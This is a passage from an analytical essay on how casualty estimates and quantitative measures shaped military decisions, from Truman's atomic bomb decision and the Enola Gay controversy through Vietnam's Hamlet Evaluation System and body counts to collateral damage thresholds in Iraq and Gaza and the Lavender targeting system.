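In 2005 J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed this literature and took a position between the two camps. He accepted Frank's finding that Japan had not decided to surrender before Hiroshima, but thought that Soviet entry into the war, continued bombing and worsening shortages could well have persuaded the emperor to seek peace before November. He concluded that the bomb was needed to end the war as early as possible, though probably not to avoid an invasion. He estimated that it saved American lives "perhaps numbering in the several thousands" and thought this was reason enough for Truman to use it.

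Walker asked why Truman spoke only of thousands of American lives saved in August 1945 if he believed then that he had saved hundreds of thousands. The question is fair, but the war was still going on, and a president might not want to tell the troops in the Pacific how many of them he had expected to lose.

More recently, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, has questioned whether Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion at all. The planners meant to bomb and to invade, and hoped for Soviet help as well. Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book, reviewed in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, that the bomb project ran without needing Truman's input and that his main contribution was to leave it alone. Truman did intervene on one point, backing Stimson's wish to spare Kyoto. Wellerstein believes that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and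 Hiroshima, and that Truman came away thinking Hiroshima was a military base rather than a city with a base in it.

The evidence comes mostly from Truman himself. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* reproduces his journal entry for 25 July, in which he wrote that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". The day before, Stimson had shown him a telegram that listed one bomb for about 6 August and the next for about 24 August. The telegram covered only the type tested in July, so Truman may not have realised that a bomb of another design would be ready at almost the same time as the first. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

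Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently. Truman may have written "purely military" because he wanted to believe it. But if Wellerstein is right, Truman didn't know that the civilians of Hiroshima were the target, so he cannot have weighed their lives against those of the soldiers he hoped to save. His December draft, in which he weighs cities against young men, would then be a later defence.

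### The Enola Gay exhibition

In 1994 the dispute reached the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, which was preparing to display part of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, for the fiftieth anniversary. The curators also planned to cover the victims and historians' doubts about the decision to drop the bomb. The Air Force Association and the American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, complained that the exhibition script was unfair to the Americans who had fought Japan, and the museum rewrote it several times.

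A change to the casualty forecast helped end the negotiations. In January 1995 the museum's director, Martin Harwit, told the Legion that he would lower the script's figure for invasion casualties from more than 200,000 to 63,000. Bernstein had drawn his attention to the lower figure in Leahy's diary. The Legion demanded that the museum cancel the exhibition, and dozens of members of Congress called for Harwit's removal. On 30 January the head of the Smithsonian, Michael Heyman, cancelled it. Harwit resigned in May, and a much simpler display of the aircraft opened in June.

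The figure of 63,000 rested on a better document than the half million, but it covered only the Kyushu landing. Veterans who were used to Truman's figure for the whole war took it to mean that the museum was cutting their likely losses by almost nine-tenths. The two numbers also counted different things. A two-sentence label could have explained both differences, but by then few people were receptive. *Casualty Estimates for the Invasion of Japan*, an essay on the controversy, notes that revisionist historians and anti-nuclear campaigners tend to favour the low estimates, while veterans and military historians generally favour the high ones.

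### The argument from lives saved

Stimson wrote that the shock of the bomb would save many times the number of lives, American and Japanese, that it would cost. As a justification for the bombings, this depends on five claims:

1. Without the bombs, the United States would have invaded Japan.
2. The invasion would have killed a very large number of people.
3. The bombs caused the surrender.
4. No less deadly course would have ended the war at a similar cost to everyone else.
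5. An attack is justified if it saves more lives than it takes.

The invasion was far from certain. It was still twelve weeks away when the first bomb fell, and Truman had approved only the landing on Kyushu. Bernstein thought it "very likely, though certainly not definite" that some combination of other measures would have ended the war before then. In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Frank, who defends the bombings, points instead to the Japanese build-up on Kyushu, which had undermined American confidence in the landing. A stronger build-up would have meant more casualties in an invasion, but it would also have made Washington less likely to go ahead with one.

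The number of deaths is just as uncertain. Some of what planners did not know would have made an invasion worse. A typhoon hit the American staging area on Okinawa on 9 October 1945, and analysts later estimated that it could have delayed the landing by up to 45 days. Giangreco points out that this might have pushed the attack near Tokyo into the season when the rice fields flood. But MacArthur expected much lower losses if the Soviet Union attacked Japan first, which it did on 9 August.

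The Soviet attack makes it hard to attribute the surrender to the bombs alone. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who used Soviet and Japanese archives, argues that the attack mattered more than Hiroshima, though he thinks neither was decisive by itself. Sadao Asada, working from Japanese wartime sources, concludes that Hiroshima forced the leaders to face defeat. In the Marshall Foundation's *Published 1954 Interview with Marshall* (1954), Marshall says that the bombs brought the surrender forward "by months". But Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, warns that American officers' opinions are poor evidence of why Japanese leaders acted as they did. The usual argument also treats the two bombs as one, although the bombing of Nagasaki saved no lives if Hiroshima and the Soviet attack were enough to end the war.

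Stimson's advisers considered a less deadly option, a demonstration on uninhabited ground, but rejected it partly because a dud would have damaged their effort to obtain a surrender. Gar Alperovitz, whose 1965 book began the revisionist case, argued that Truman should have promised that Japan could keep its emperor. He cited a July message in which Foreign Minister Togo named unconditional surrender as the obstacle to peace. Frank answers that Japan's ambassador in Moscow suggested almost exactly those terms to Togo that month, and Togo turned them down. His refusal is strong evidence against the claim that a promise would have worked in July, but weaker evidence about what Togo's government would have accepted after the Soviet Union attacked.

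Someone could accept all of this and still object that a state may never deliberately destroy cities full of civilians. Better casualty estimates cannot settle that objection. Truman seems to have felt some of its force, since in the same draft where he weighed young men against cities, he called the bombing "the wholesale slaughter of human beings".

### The sum

The disagreement about American lives can be written as a multiplication:

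Expected American deaths avoided = probability that the invasion would have gone ahead × expected American deaths if it did

The table uses three death tolls from the dispute. The committee forecast 25,000 deaths for a campaign confined to Kyushu and 46,000 for the longest campaign, and Truman gave 500,000 in his memoirs.

| Probability of invasion | 25,000 deaths | 46,000 deaths | 500,000 deaths |
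|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 4,600 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | 12,500 | 23,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 46,000 | 500,000 |

This calculation is simplified in several ways. It assumes the bombs were certain to prevent any invasion that would otherwise have happened. It leaves out the Americans Walker had in mind, who would have died in the air, at sea or in prison camps while the war went on. It also treats the probability of an invasion and its death toll as independent, though they are probably linked. An invasion was most likely if Japan's leaders were determined to fight on, which would also have made it bloodier. To allow for this, the calculation should use the death toll expected in the invasions that would actually have happened, rather than an average over all those planners could imagine.

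Even so, the table shows why the historians' dispute over documents cannot settle how many lives the bomb saved. The largest result is 200 times the smallest. Someone who thinks an invasion had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, but would have killed half a million people, gets 50,000 lives saved, which is more than the 46,000 for someone who is certain of the invasion and accepts the committee's forecast.

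Estimates of deaths from the two bombs by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Only two of the nine results are above that range, and both depend on the half-million figure. Anyone who uses the committee's forecasts to claim that the bombs saved more people than they killed therefore has to include non-Americans among those saved.

### The claim that Japan would have surrendered anyway

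The best-known opposing forecast also came from the US government. In July 1946 the Strategic Bombing Survey, a civilian study that Truman had ordered, concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and "in all probability prior to 1 November 1945". It said this would have happened even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. If so, the probability of an invasion was close to zero, and the bombs saved almost no lives by preventing one.

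The Survey's staff had questioned surviving leaders in Japan, which gives their opinion some weight. But like Stimson, they were predicting something that did not happen, and they were more confident than their evidence allowed. The men they questioned already knew how the war had ended and were living under American occupation. Newman reexamined the interrogations in the 1990s and found that most of the testimony suggested a longer war. The Survey was also a study of air power, which may have inclined its staff to conclude that conventional bombing was enough.

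One of the Survey's own reports, quoted by Bernstein, said that defeat is a military event but "the recognition of the defeat is a political act". Shortages of oil and food show that Japan was losing, but they do not establish when the emperor and six quarrelling ministers and commanders would have admitted it. Surrender before November was quite possible, as Bernstein and Walker both say, but the Survey had no good grounds for "certainly".

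### The people left out

Multiplying a probability by American deaths leaves out most of the people whose lives were at stake. Some of them lived under Japanese occupation in China, Vietnam, the Dutch East Indies and elsewhere, where war, hunger and forced labour were killing civilians. Bernstein cites an estimate by Newman of about 100,000 deaths a week across the region, or 1.1 million over the eleven weeks between mid-August and the end of October. Other estimates are much lower. One puts the wartime average in China at 100,000 to 200,000 deaths a month, with tens of thousands more in the rest of occupied Asia. Even at the lower end of that range, eleven more weeks of war would have killed about 250,000 people in China alone.

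These deaths are a serious reason to value an early surrender, whatever one thinks of the bomb as a way to get it. American leaders said little about them when making their case for the bomb. Stimson's forecast was of American casualties, with further losses among the Allies and the enemy. Truman usually counted only Americans, though his 1953 letter added an equal number of the enemy. Historians added Newman's argument later as a defence of the bombing. It could still be a good defence, but it can't explain why the United States dropped the bombs.

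The bombs killed Japanese civilians, but a longer war would have killed civilians too, through air raids, ground fighting and above all hunger. Frank argues that the naval blockade threatened millions of Japanese with starvation, and some people in Japan just after the surrender thought that ten million might die. Koichi Kido, one of the emperor's closest advisers, later credited the bomb with saving twenty million Japanese. Curtis LeMay, who had directed the firebombing of Japan's cities, said of the Japanese, "We didn't give a damn about them at the time."

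A count that includes these people can favour the bombs by a wide margin, but its baseline is odd. Many of the Japanese it counts as saved would otherwise have died from an American blockade and air raids, which the US government could have eased or stopped.

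## How a number gains authority over a decision

Stimson gave no source for his estimate of a million casualties, yet Truman's staff later changed the President's letter to match it. Historians and sociologists have proposed several explanations for how a figure becomes so influential, few of which depend on the figure being accurate.

### From judgement to calculation

The historian Porter (1996) argues in *Culture of Objectivity* that unspoken expertise works best inside a close group whose members know whom to believe. Officials who answer to strangers need explicit, impersonal methods, which numbers provide. Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* argues that a rule of calculation lets an official with little personal authority make a decision without appearing to.

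One of Porter's examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Modern cost-benefit analysis developed in agencies like the Corps, and *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter, 2007) presents it as an answer to distrust. The engineers still used judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's 1995 book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how they protected their reputation for impartiality while allowing for the habits of Congress. The method's limits showed when a strong lobby, such as the railways, opposed a project.

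To apply such a rule, people must first put unlike things on one scale, which sociologists call commensuration. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) distinguishes numbers that only label things, such as the number on a tank's turret, from numbers that commensurate. The ratio of American to enemy deaths, which the US Army favoured as a measure of progress in Vietnam, is the second kind. Using it implies that enough enemy deaths can offset any American death, and a commander could improve it for years without bringing the war any closer to an end. Still, some comparison of unlike things is unavoidable. The proportionality rule itself requires commanders to weigh dead civilians against military advantage, though it gives them no common unit.

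Figures also tend to lose their caveats as they move up an organisation. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption, in which somebody draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Some of this is unavoidable, because no president has time to read raw intercepts. But the recipient can no longer check the conclusion and can only decide how far to trust the sender. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officials gave the impression of having reliable intelligence that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. The judgement rested on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. The planners who deleted the casualty table in June 1945 went further and kept the conclusion from the Joint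 Chiefs as well.

Somebody also chooses which options get a number. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success in this important mission", but he did not estimate what they would achieve. Friedman and colleagues observe that he also did not address whether the gain would justify sending them. A plan could be the best available whether it raised the chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent or from 40 to 80 per cent, but far fewer people would think the smaller gain worth a longer war. US Army doctrine encouraged the omission by directing planners to find the action most likely to succeed, without necessarily requiring them to consider how likely that was.

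### Figures that serve a purpose

Political scientists Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill, who edited the 2010 book *Sex, Drugs and Body Counts*, ask who benefits from a number. Officials can use a large number to show that a problem deserves money or force, and journalists need one to have a story. Andreas said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sex, Drugs and Body Counts* that reporters on deadline tend to print "a scary big number" and not follow it up.

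For years, politicians and journalists put the dead of the Bosnian war at 200,000 or more. In 2007, researchers in Sarajevo who had listed the victims by name counted about 97,000. The larger figure could last without anybody lying, because people who had wanted the West to intervene found it useful, and checking it took years of work that few others had reason to do.

Eyal Weizman, an architect who studies how armies use law and space, argues in *The Least of All Possible Evils* (2011) that calculating the lesser evil makes violence easier to continue, because critics who join the argument over how much harm is acceptable stop asking whether to inflict any. One of his examples is Israel's West Bank barrier. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court ordered the army to reroute part of it, reasoning that another route would hurt Palestinian villagers much less and reduce security only slightly. The villagers'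 lawyers won the case, but they also helped to produce a barrier that had the court's approval.

The same thing can happen with a casualty forecast. If planners compare a strike that would kill 20 civilians with one that would kill 50, they can present the 20 deaths as 30 lives saved and stop discussing the option of not attacking. Weizman is less convincing when he suggests that such calculations make matters worse overall. The villagers who kept their fields were better off than under the original route, and nobody knows whether refusing to argue about routes would have stopped the barrier.

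### A test for legitimation

All these mechanisms can apply to figures that officials really use, so showing that a number was persuasive or convenient doesn't show that it was a pretext. A better test of whether a number informed a decision is whether a different number would have changed the choice. If not, the number could only legitimize the decision.

A test of whether a forecast influenced a decision must use an alternative number from the range that the evidence allowed at the time. Suppose a commander would cancel a strike at 30 expected civilian deaths and receives an estimate of three. Changing the estimate to four would make no difference, but the estimate still informed the decision, because the analyst might have reported 30 and the commander would then have cancelled the strike. The test must also name a person, because a forecast may settle the matter for a hesitant minister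 but have no effect on a president who has already made up his mind.

McGeorge Bundy, who had drafted most of Stimson's 1947 article, was National Security Adviser in February 1965, when he urged President Lyndon Johnson to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam. In his memorandum, he put the odds of success between 25 and 75 per cent, but wrote that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", in part because it would weaken the charge that "we did not do all that we could have done". By his own account, no probability in that range would have changed his advice. Other figures, such as the number of aircrew he expected to lose, might have changed it.

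Few officials are so frank, and a thick file of estimates is poor evidence that anybody used them, because organisations also gather information to look rational. Martha Feldman and James March argued this in a 1981 article that the management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises. To apply the test properly, a historian would need to see the same decision made with a different number. In Vietnam, a computer's rounding rule came close to providing that comparison.

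### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary from 1961 to 1968, had run Ford and brought its quantitative methods to the Pentagon. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading the security of rural settlements from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). At first, American district advisers assigned the grades based on their own impressions. After two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, the government hired a defence consultancy to design a more objective system, making the shift from personal judgement to a rule that Porter describes.

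*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reconstructs how the revised system worked. Advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some monthly and some quarterly. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated the five grades, A to E, as equally likely, then updated those probabilities with each answer using Bayes's rule. It calculated the expected score, counting an A as five points and an E as one, and rounded it to a whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into a single grade.

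As an invented example, suppose an adviser reports no attack this quarter, and the designers believe this answer has a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.3 in a D and 0.1 in an E. The updated probabilities of the five grades are then 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, and the expected score is 3.8, which rounds to 4, or a B. If the designers had instead believed the probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the same report would give about 3.3, which rounds to 3, or a C.

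The designers got some of these probabilities by writing to officers in the field, telling each one, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. Planners who received a hamlet's grade saw neither this disagreement nor the unrounded scores, which the computer never printed or saved. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption was now part of the program.

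### Hamlets on either side of a cut-off

Air planners used the grades, among other things, to decide where to strike. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence, and corps commanders planned most of those in advance under a quota.

The effects of bombing are hard to learn by comparing bombed villages with others, because planners tend to bomb places where the insurgency is already growing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the way scores were rounded. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5, though the difference between the two hamlets was meaningless. They found the old probability tables among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. The questionnaire answers had survived on computer tapes that lawyers subpoenaed in a case involving IBM. They used both to recalculate the lost scores, then compared about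 12,200 hamlets just above or below a cut-off.

Falling just below a grade cutoff raised the share of months with an air or artillery strike near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 per cent. The increase varied between grades.

| Cut-off | Monthly chance of a strike, just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | about 5% | about 10% |
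| B and C | about 25% | about 30% |
| C and D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D and E | about 55% | nearly 75% |

Hamlets just above and just below a cut-off had been alike before the computer graded them. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades that planners never received, and falling below a cut-off that year made no difference to later bombing. This is strong evidence that the letter grade itself affected the bombing. The grade therefore passes the test for informing a decision, since a different grade would have changed what happened. But near a cut-off it was close to arbitrary, because the difference between an A and a B carried almost no information about the hamlet.

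The bombing also worked against its purpose of weakening the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south. Dell and Querubin estimated the effect on a hamlet of going from no strikes to the average level, which meant being hit in about one month in four, over the rest of the American war.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
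| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong presence in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |

Village guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so their growth suggests that bombing produced new insurgents rather than just moving existing ones around. The most likely reason is anger at civilian deaths. Half the bombs from the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, and many guerrillas lived among the villagers anyway. The next quarter's questionnaire then recorded the deterioration, which lowered the grade and brought more bombing. A planner who saw only the grades would have taken each fall as a reason for another strike.

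These estimates are less exact than they look in the table. Given the standard error, the rise in guerrilla squads could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 49 points. The method also applies only to hamlets where the grade determined whether they were bombed, so it reveals little about strikes on targets that planners knew well and would have bombed anyway. Advisers might have misreported conditions in bombed hamlets, but troop records and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers show effects in the same direction.

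### The body count

In Vietnam, the US Army measured much of its progress in enemy dead. It used the body count because American strategy aimed for a "crossover point" where the Viet Cong would lose people faster than it could recruit them. Commanders could not tell whether they had reached that point without counting the dead.

Espeland and Stevens use "reactivity" to mean the way people change their behaviour when it is measured. A unit under pressure to report bodies could kill more insurgents, but it could also invent bodies or list dead civilians as Viet Cong. In 1970 the Army's general counsel looked into whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Dell and Querubin cite research which found that similar incentives in Colombia led to civilian deaths.

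Many commanders came to distrust the figures. For his book *The War Managers*, the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam. About six in ten said that units had often inflated the count, and one called it "a fake". Only 19 per cent said that the whole chain of command had carefully followed the rules of engagement before the My Lai massacre became public in late 1969, while 15 per cent said that the rules hardly figured in day-to-day operations. The rest thought troops had followed them fairly well. The generals answered after the United States had lost interest in defending the war, when it was easier to be candid but also to blame the system.

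A false count also corrupts the record used to check forecasts. Suppose a staff expects an attack to kill ten Viet Cong and no civilians, but the attack kills four Viet Cong and six farmers. If the unit reports ten dead Viet Cong, the forecast looks perfect, and the staff will trust its method next time.

The US Marine Corps, which ran the northernmost region, instead recorded what its units put into protecting and helping villages, and it placed small groups of marines alongside local forces. Hamlets just on the marines' side of the boundary with the Army suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just across it, and their residents thought better of the Americans. The Marine Corps example shows that the Army could have chosen to count something else, but it can't show that a better measure produced better results, because the marines fought differently for reasons much older than their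 statistics.

### Experiments with security officials

Intelligence agencies fear that a percentage will make a guess look scientific and prompt leaders to act. Friedman and colleagues call this the illusion of rigour. They tested for it in 407 national security officials, mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

In one experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Half read probabilities in words, such as "likely", and half read percentages. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

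The percentages did not make people keener to act. Among the online participants, they lowered support for acting by 0.45 points. The results for officials are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. In the main group of 208, support fell by an average of 0.10 points across all scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the drone strike scenario showed no clear effect. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario. Their support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from the hostage scenario, though the evidence against the illusion of rigour is broader.

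That story suggests a possible reason for the caution. Analysts think it likely (65 per cent) that the hostages are in a certain compound and, if they are, very likely (80 per cent) that special forces can bring them out alive. A reader given the percentages can multiply them to get a 52 per cent chance that the rescue will work. A reader given only the words can't do this calculation and may think the odds are much better. The researchers did not establish whether participants reasoned this way.

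In another experiment, participants produced the probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, mostly about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few about the future. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a false statement a 95 per cent probability scores about 0.90, while someone who gives it 80 per cent scores 0.64.

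Officials who answered in percentages did 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven verbal categories. They gave extreme answers more often, and overconfidence accounted for the gap. Part of the gap depends on how the researchers turned words into numbers, and it shrank to 6 per cent when they used the meanings people typically give these words. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters, and there was no significant difference among the better half of the officials. Training may help, since Friedman (2025) found in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of it significantly improved officials' performance.

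These results don't refute Porter's theory, which concerns a different audience. The participants were deciding for themselves and did not have to defend their choices to a hostile legislature or a grieving public. A percentage may make a colonel more careful in private and still help a minister silence critics later. The experiments suggest that a number is most dangerous when used by the person who came up with it, which is a reason to question how analysts arrive at figures before questioning how leaders read them.

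### What vague words hide

A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq said it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". The objection to this policy is that words obscure an analyst's judgement even more than numbers do. Under the official American scale, "very likely" can mean anything from 80 per cent to just short of near-certainty. Analysts can also reinterpret a vague word after the event so that they appear to have been right. The Defense Intelligence Agency's list had 34 terms of probability for readers to remember, and other agencies defined some of them differently.

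Better definitions of probability words would help. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) built scales from evidence of how people understand these words, and readers followed them better than the scales that American and British intelligence bodies were using. But even a well-understood word covers a range of probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the kinds of categories that analysts use. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. The computer in Saigon discarded the same kind of information whenever it turned a score into a letter.

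The agencies are right that a bare percentage doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is, but the word "likely" doesn't either. Replacing the percentage with the word only hides the probability. Bundy's range of 25 to 75 per cent showed how little he knew far more clearly than "a reasonable chance" would have.

Critics can also check a number. Fact-checkers could refute Trump's claim that each boat strike saved 25,000 lives. If he had said only that each strike saved many American lives, they would have had nothing to check. Historians have likewise been unable to refute Truman's "thousands and thousands".

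## Collateral damage estimates and thresholds for permitted civilian deaths

Planners in Vietnam could bomb a hamlet because of its grade without predicting how many residents would die. American forces now have a written method that analysts use to estimate the civilian casualties from a planned strike. Commanders have often compared this estimate with a casualty threshold to decide who must approve the strike.

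### How the American estimate works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method in detail, though a later edition is classified. The process starts with a no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other places that the law of war normally protects. The list helps only if a building's entry is correct and up to date, which apparently was not the case for the school in Minab. The 2009 edition also required images of the target area to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested the area had changed.

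Next, analysts look up the weapon's collateral effects radius. This is the distance within which the weapon could seriously harm civilians, with an allowance for it missing its aim point. They draw a circle with this radius around the target and look for civilians or civilian buildings inside it. If they find none, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they move up to the next of five levels, where they use more specific information and try to shrink the danger area.

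| Level | What the analyst uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers any conventional weapon in the American inventory |
| 2 | A general radius for guided weapons |
| 3 | The radius of the particular warhead |
| 4 | The same warhead, normally set to explode underground or inside the target, and the strength of nearby buildings |
| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties |

People outside the radius still face some risk. At the first three levels, its edge is the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has a less than 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Analysts forecast casualties only at level 5, so a strike that passes at any of the first four levels has no casualty forecast.

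The calculation at level 5 is simple:

Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

A table for the region gives the number of people per 1,000 square feet for each type of building, such as homes, schools and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 for people close to the explosion and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half of the radius reaches.

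Suppose a four-storey block of flats, measuring 60 feet by 50 feet, stands beside the target. Its total floor area is 12,000 square feet, half of which lies within the radius. If the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night, the estimate is 12 casualties by day and 24 by night. The lower casualty factor reduces these estimates to three and six.

Suppose a strike is estimated to cause 12 casualties by day and between 16 and 30 at night. If the threshold is 15, the analyst rates the strike "low" and adds the restriction "Day attack only". "Low" here means only that the estimate does not exceed the threshold, so with a threshold of 30 the night attack would also be "low". If the estimates for every time of day exceed the threshold, the strike needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that power.

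### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that casualty analysis is "not an exact science" and that nobody should present the result as a precise count. Their method assumes that weapons work as designed. It excludes people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition set off by a bomb. The Joint Chiefs also note that most incidents of civilian harm result from misidentifying the target, which changing the formula cannot fix.

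Some of these simplifications make the estimate too low, while others make it too high. Analysts round the radius up, and the population table uses maximum densities for each activity. The Joint Chiefs call the overall result conservative, but no one can confirm that without comparing many estimates with what happened.

Analysts also have some discretion. They can base the calculation on the nearest building, on the weakest one or on each building separately. The weaker they assume the construction is, the higher the estimate can be. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to be consistent and to brief the commander on their assumptions, but the standard worksheet has no column for a margin of error. An analyst whose first result is 16 against a threshold of 15 may therefore be able to get below the threshold by choosing a different defensible assumption.

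### Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the threshold for strikes on senior leaders was 30 civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting at the time, told CBS News that his team could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on someone like Saddam Hussein. At 30, they had to ask President George W. Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for approval.

Garlasco recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. According to the CBS interview quoted by the political blog Crooks and Liars (2007), the strikes killed nobody on the target list but killed "a couple of hundred civilians at least". That is an average of about four civilians per strike, so many of the strikes could have stayed far below the threshold.

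The threshold did not limit strikes that were unlikely to succeed. If each strike had a one-in-ten chance of killing its target, and the chances were independent, the probability of 50 failures in a row would have been about half of one per cent. So the real chance of success was probably much lower than one in ten. Planners who had known this might have found four civilian deaths per strike excessive for such a small expected military advantage.

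Human Rights Watch concluded that the problem in the air war came mainly from strikes on leaders who were moving around. Planners often located these men by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within about 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, which in a city can contain many houses, so estimating the number of people in one house was of limited use.

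Strikes on fixed targets went better. In a passage of the study reproduced in an ICRC casebook, a senior official at US Central Command recalled that staff had estimated the damage for these targets many months before the war. They briefed Bush on between 24 and 28 targets with high estimates. They also made estimates for targets that appeared during the fighting, but "very quickly". The ICRC's *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage* presents the American and British estimates in Iraq as an example of precautions that reduced civilian harm. This is compatible with the failed strikes on leaders, since the method works best when planners have time and know where the target is.

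### The limits in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. At 1 p.m. that day, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers much broader authority to strike in Gaza, according to Ynetnews's summary of a December 2024 New York Times investigation. These officers could now approve an attack that endangered up to 20 civilians, even if the target was a junior militant at home with his family.

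According to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation, the military authorised strikes on some senior Hamas leaders that could kill more than 100 civilians. An order of 8 October let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Israeli officials told the Times that the limit was a precaution to restrict the number of strikes, but the legal scholar Michael Schmitt warned that officers might treat it as a quota. The military dropped the limit two days after issuing the order.

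Israeli intelligence officers had described similar limits eight months earlier in +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024). One remembered a limit of 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another, whom the magazine calls B., remembered 15 and said that the limit later fell to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again.

| Campaign | Target | Reported limit on civilian deaths |
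|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Senior leaders | 29 |
| Against the Islamic State | Low-level commander | Typically 0 |
| Gaza, early in the war | Junior militant | 15 or 20, for a time 5 |
| Gaza | Battalion or brigade commander | Over 100 on several occasions |

The figure for the campaign against the Islamic State comes from General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the campaign, who said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The limits may not be fully comparable, because the American worksheet estimates casualties, which can include the injured, while Garlasco and the Israeli officers spoke of people killed. Still, the gap between 0 and 15 for a junior fighter is too large for this difference in definitions to explain.

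### Lavender

Such limits mattered more in this war because Israel was no longer attacking only a few dozen senior commanders. Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the military used a machine-learning system called Lavender to find junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests that such a system might use evidence such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones.

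At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. The officers said the military then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

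A 10 per cent error rate would mean 3,700 wrongly marked people, but the real number could be higher or lower. The military did not attack everyone on the list, but B. said that when targets ran short, officers lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so the error rate among them was probably above 10 per cent. Being linked to Hamas is also different from fighting for it, and an officer who had worked with the system's developers said its training data included civil defence workers.

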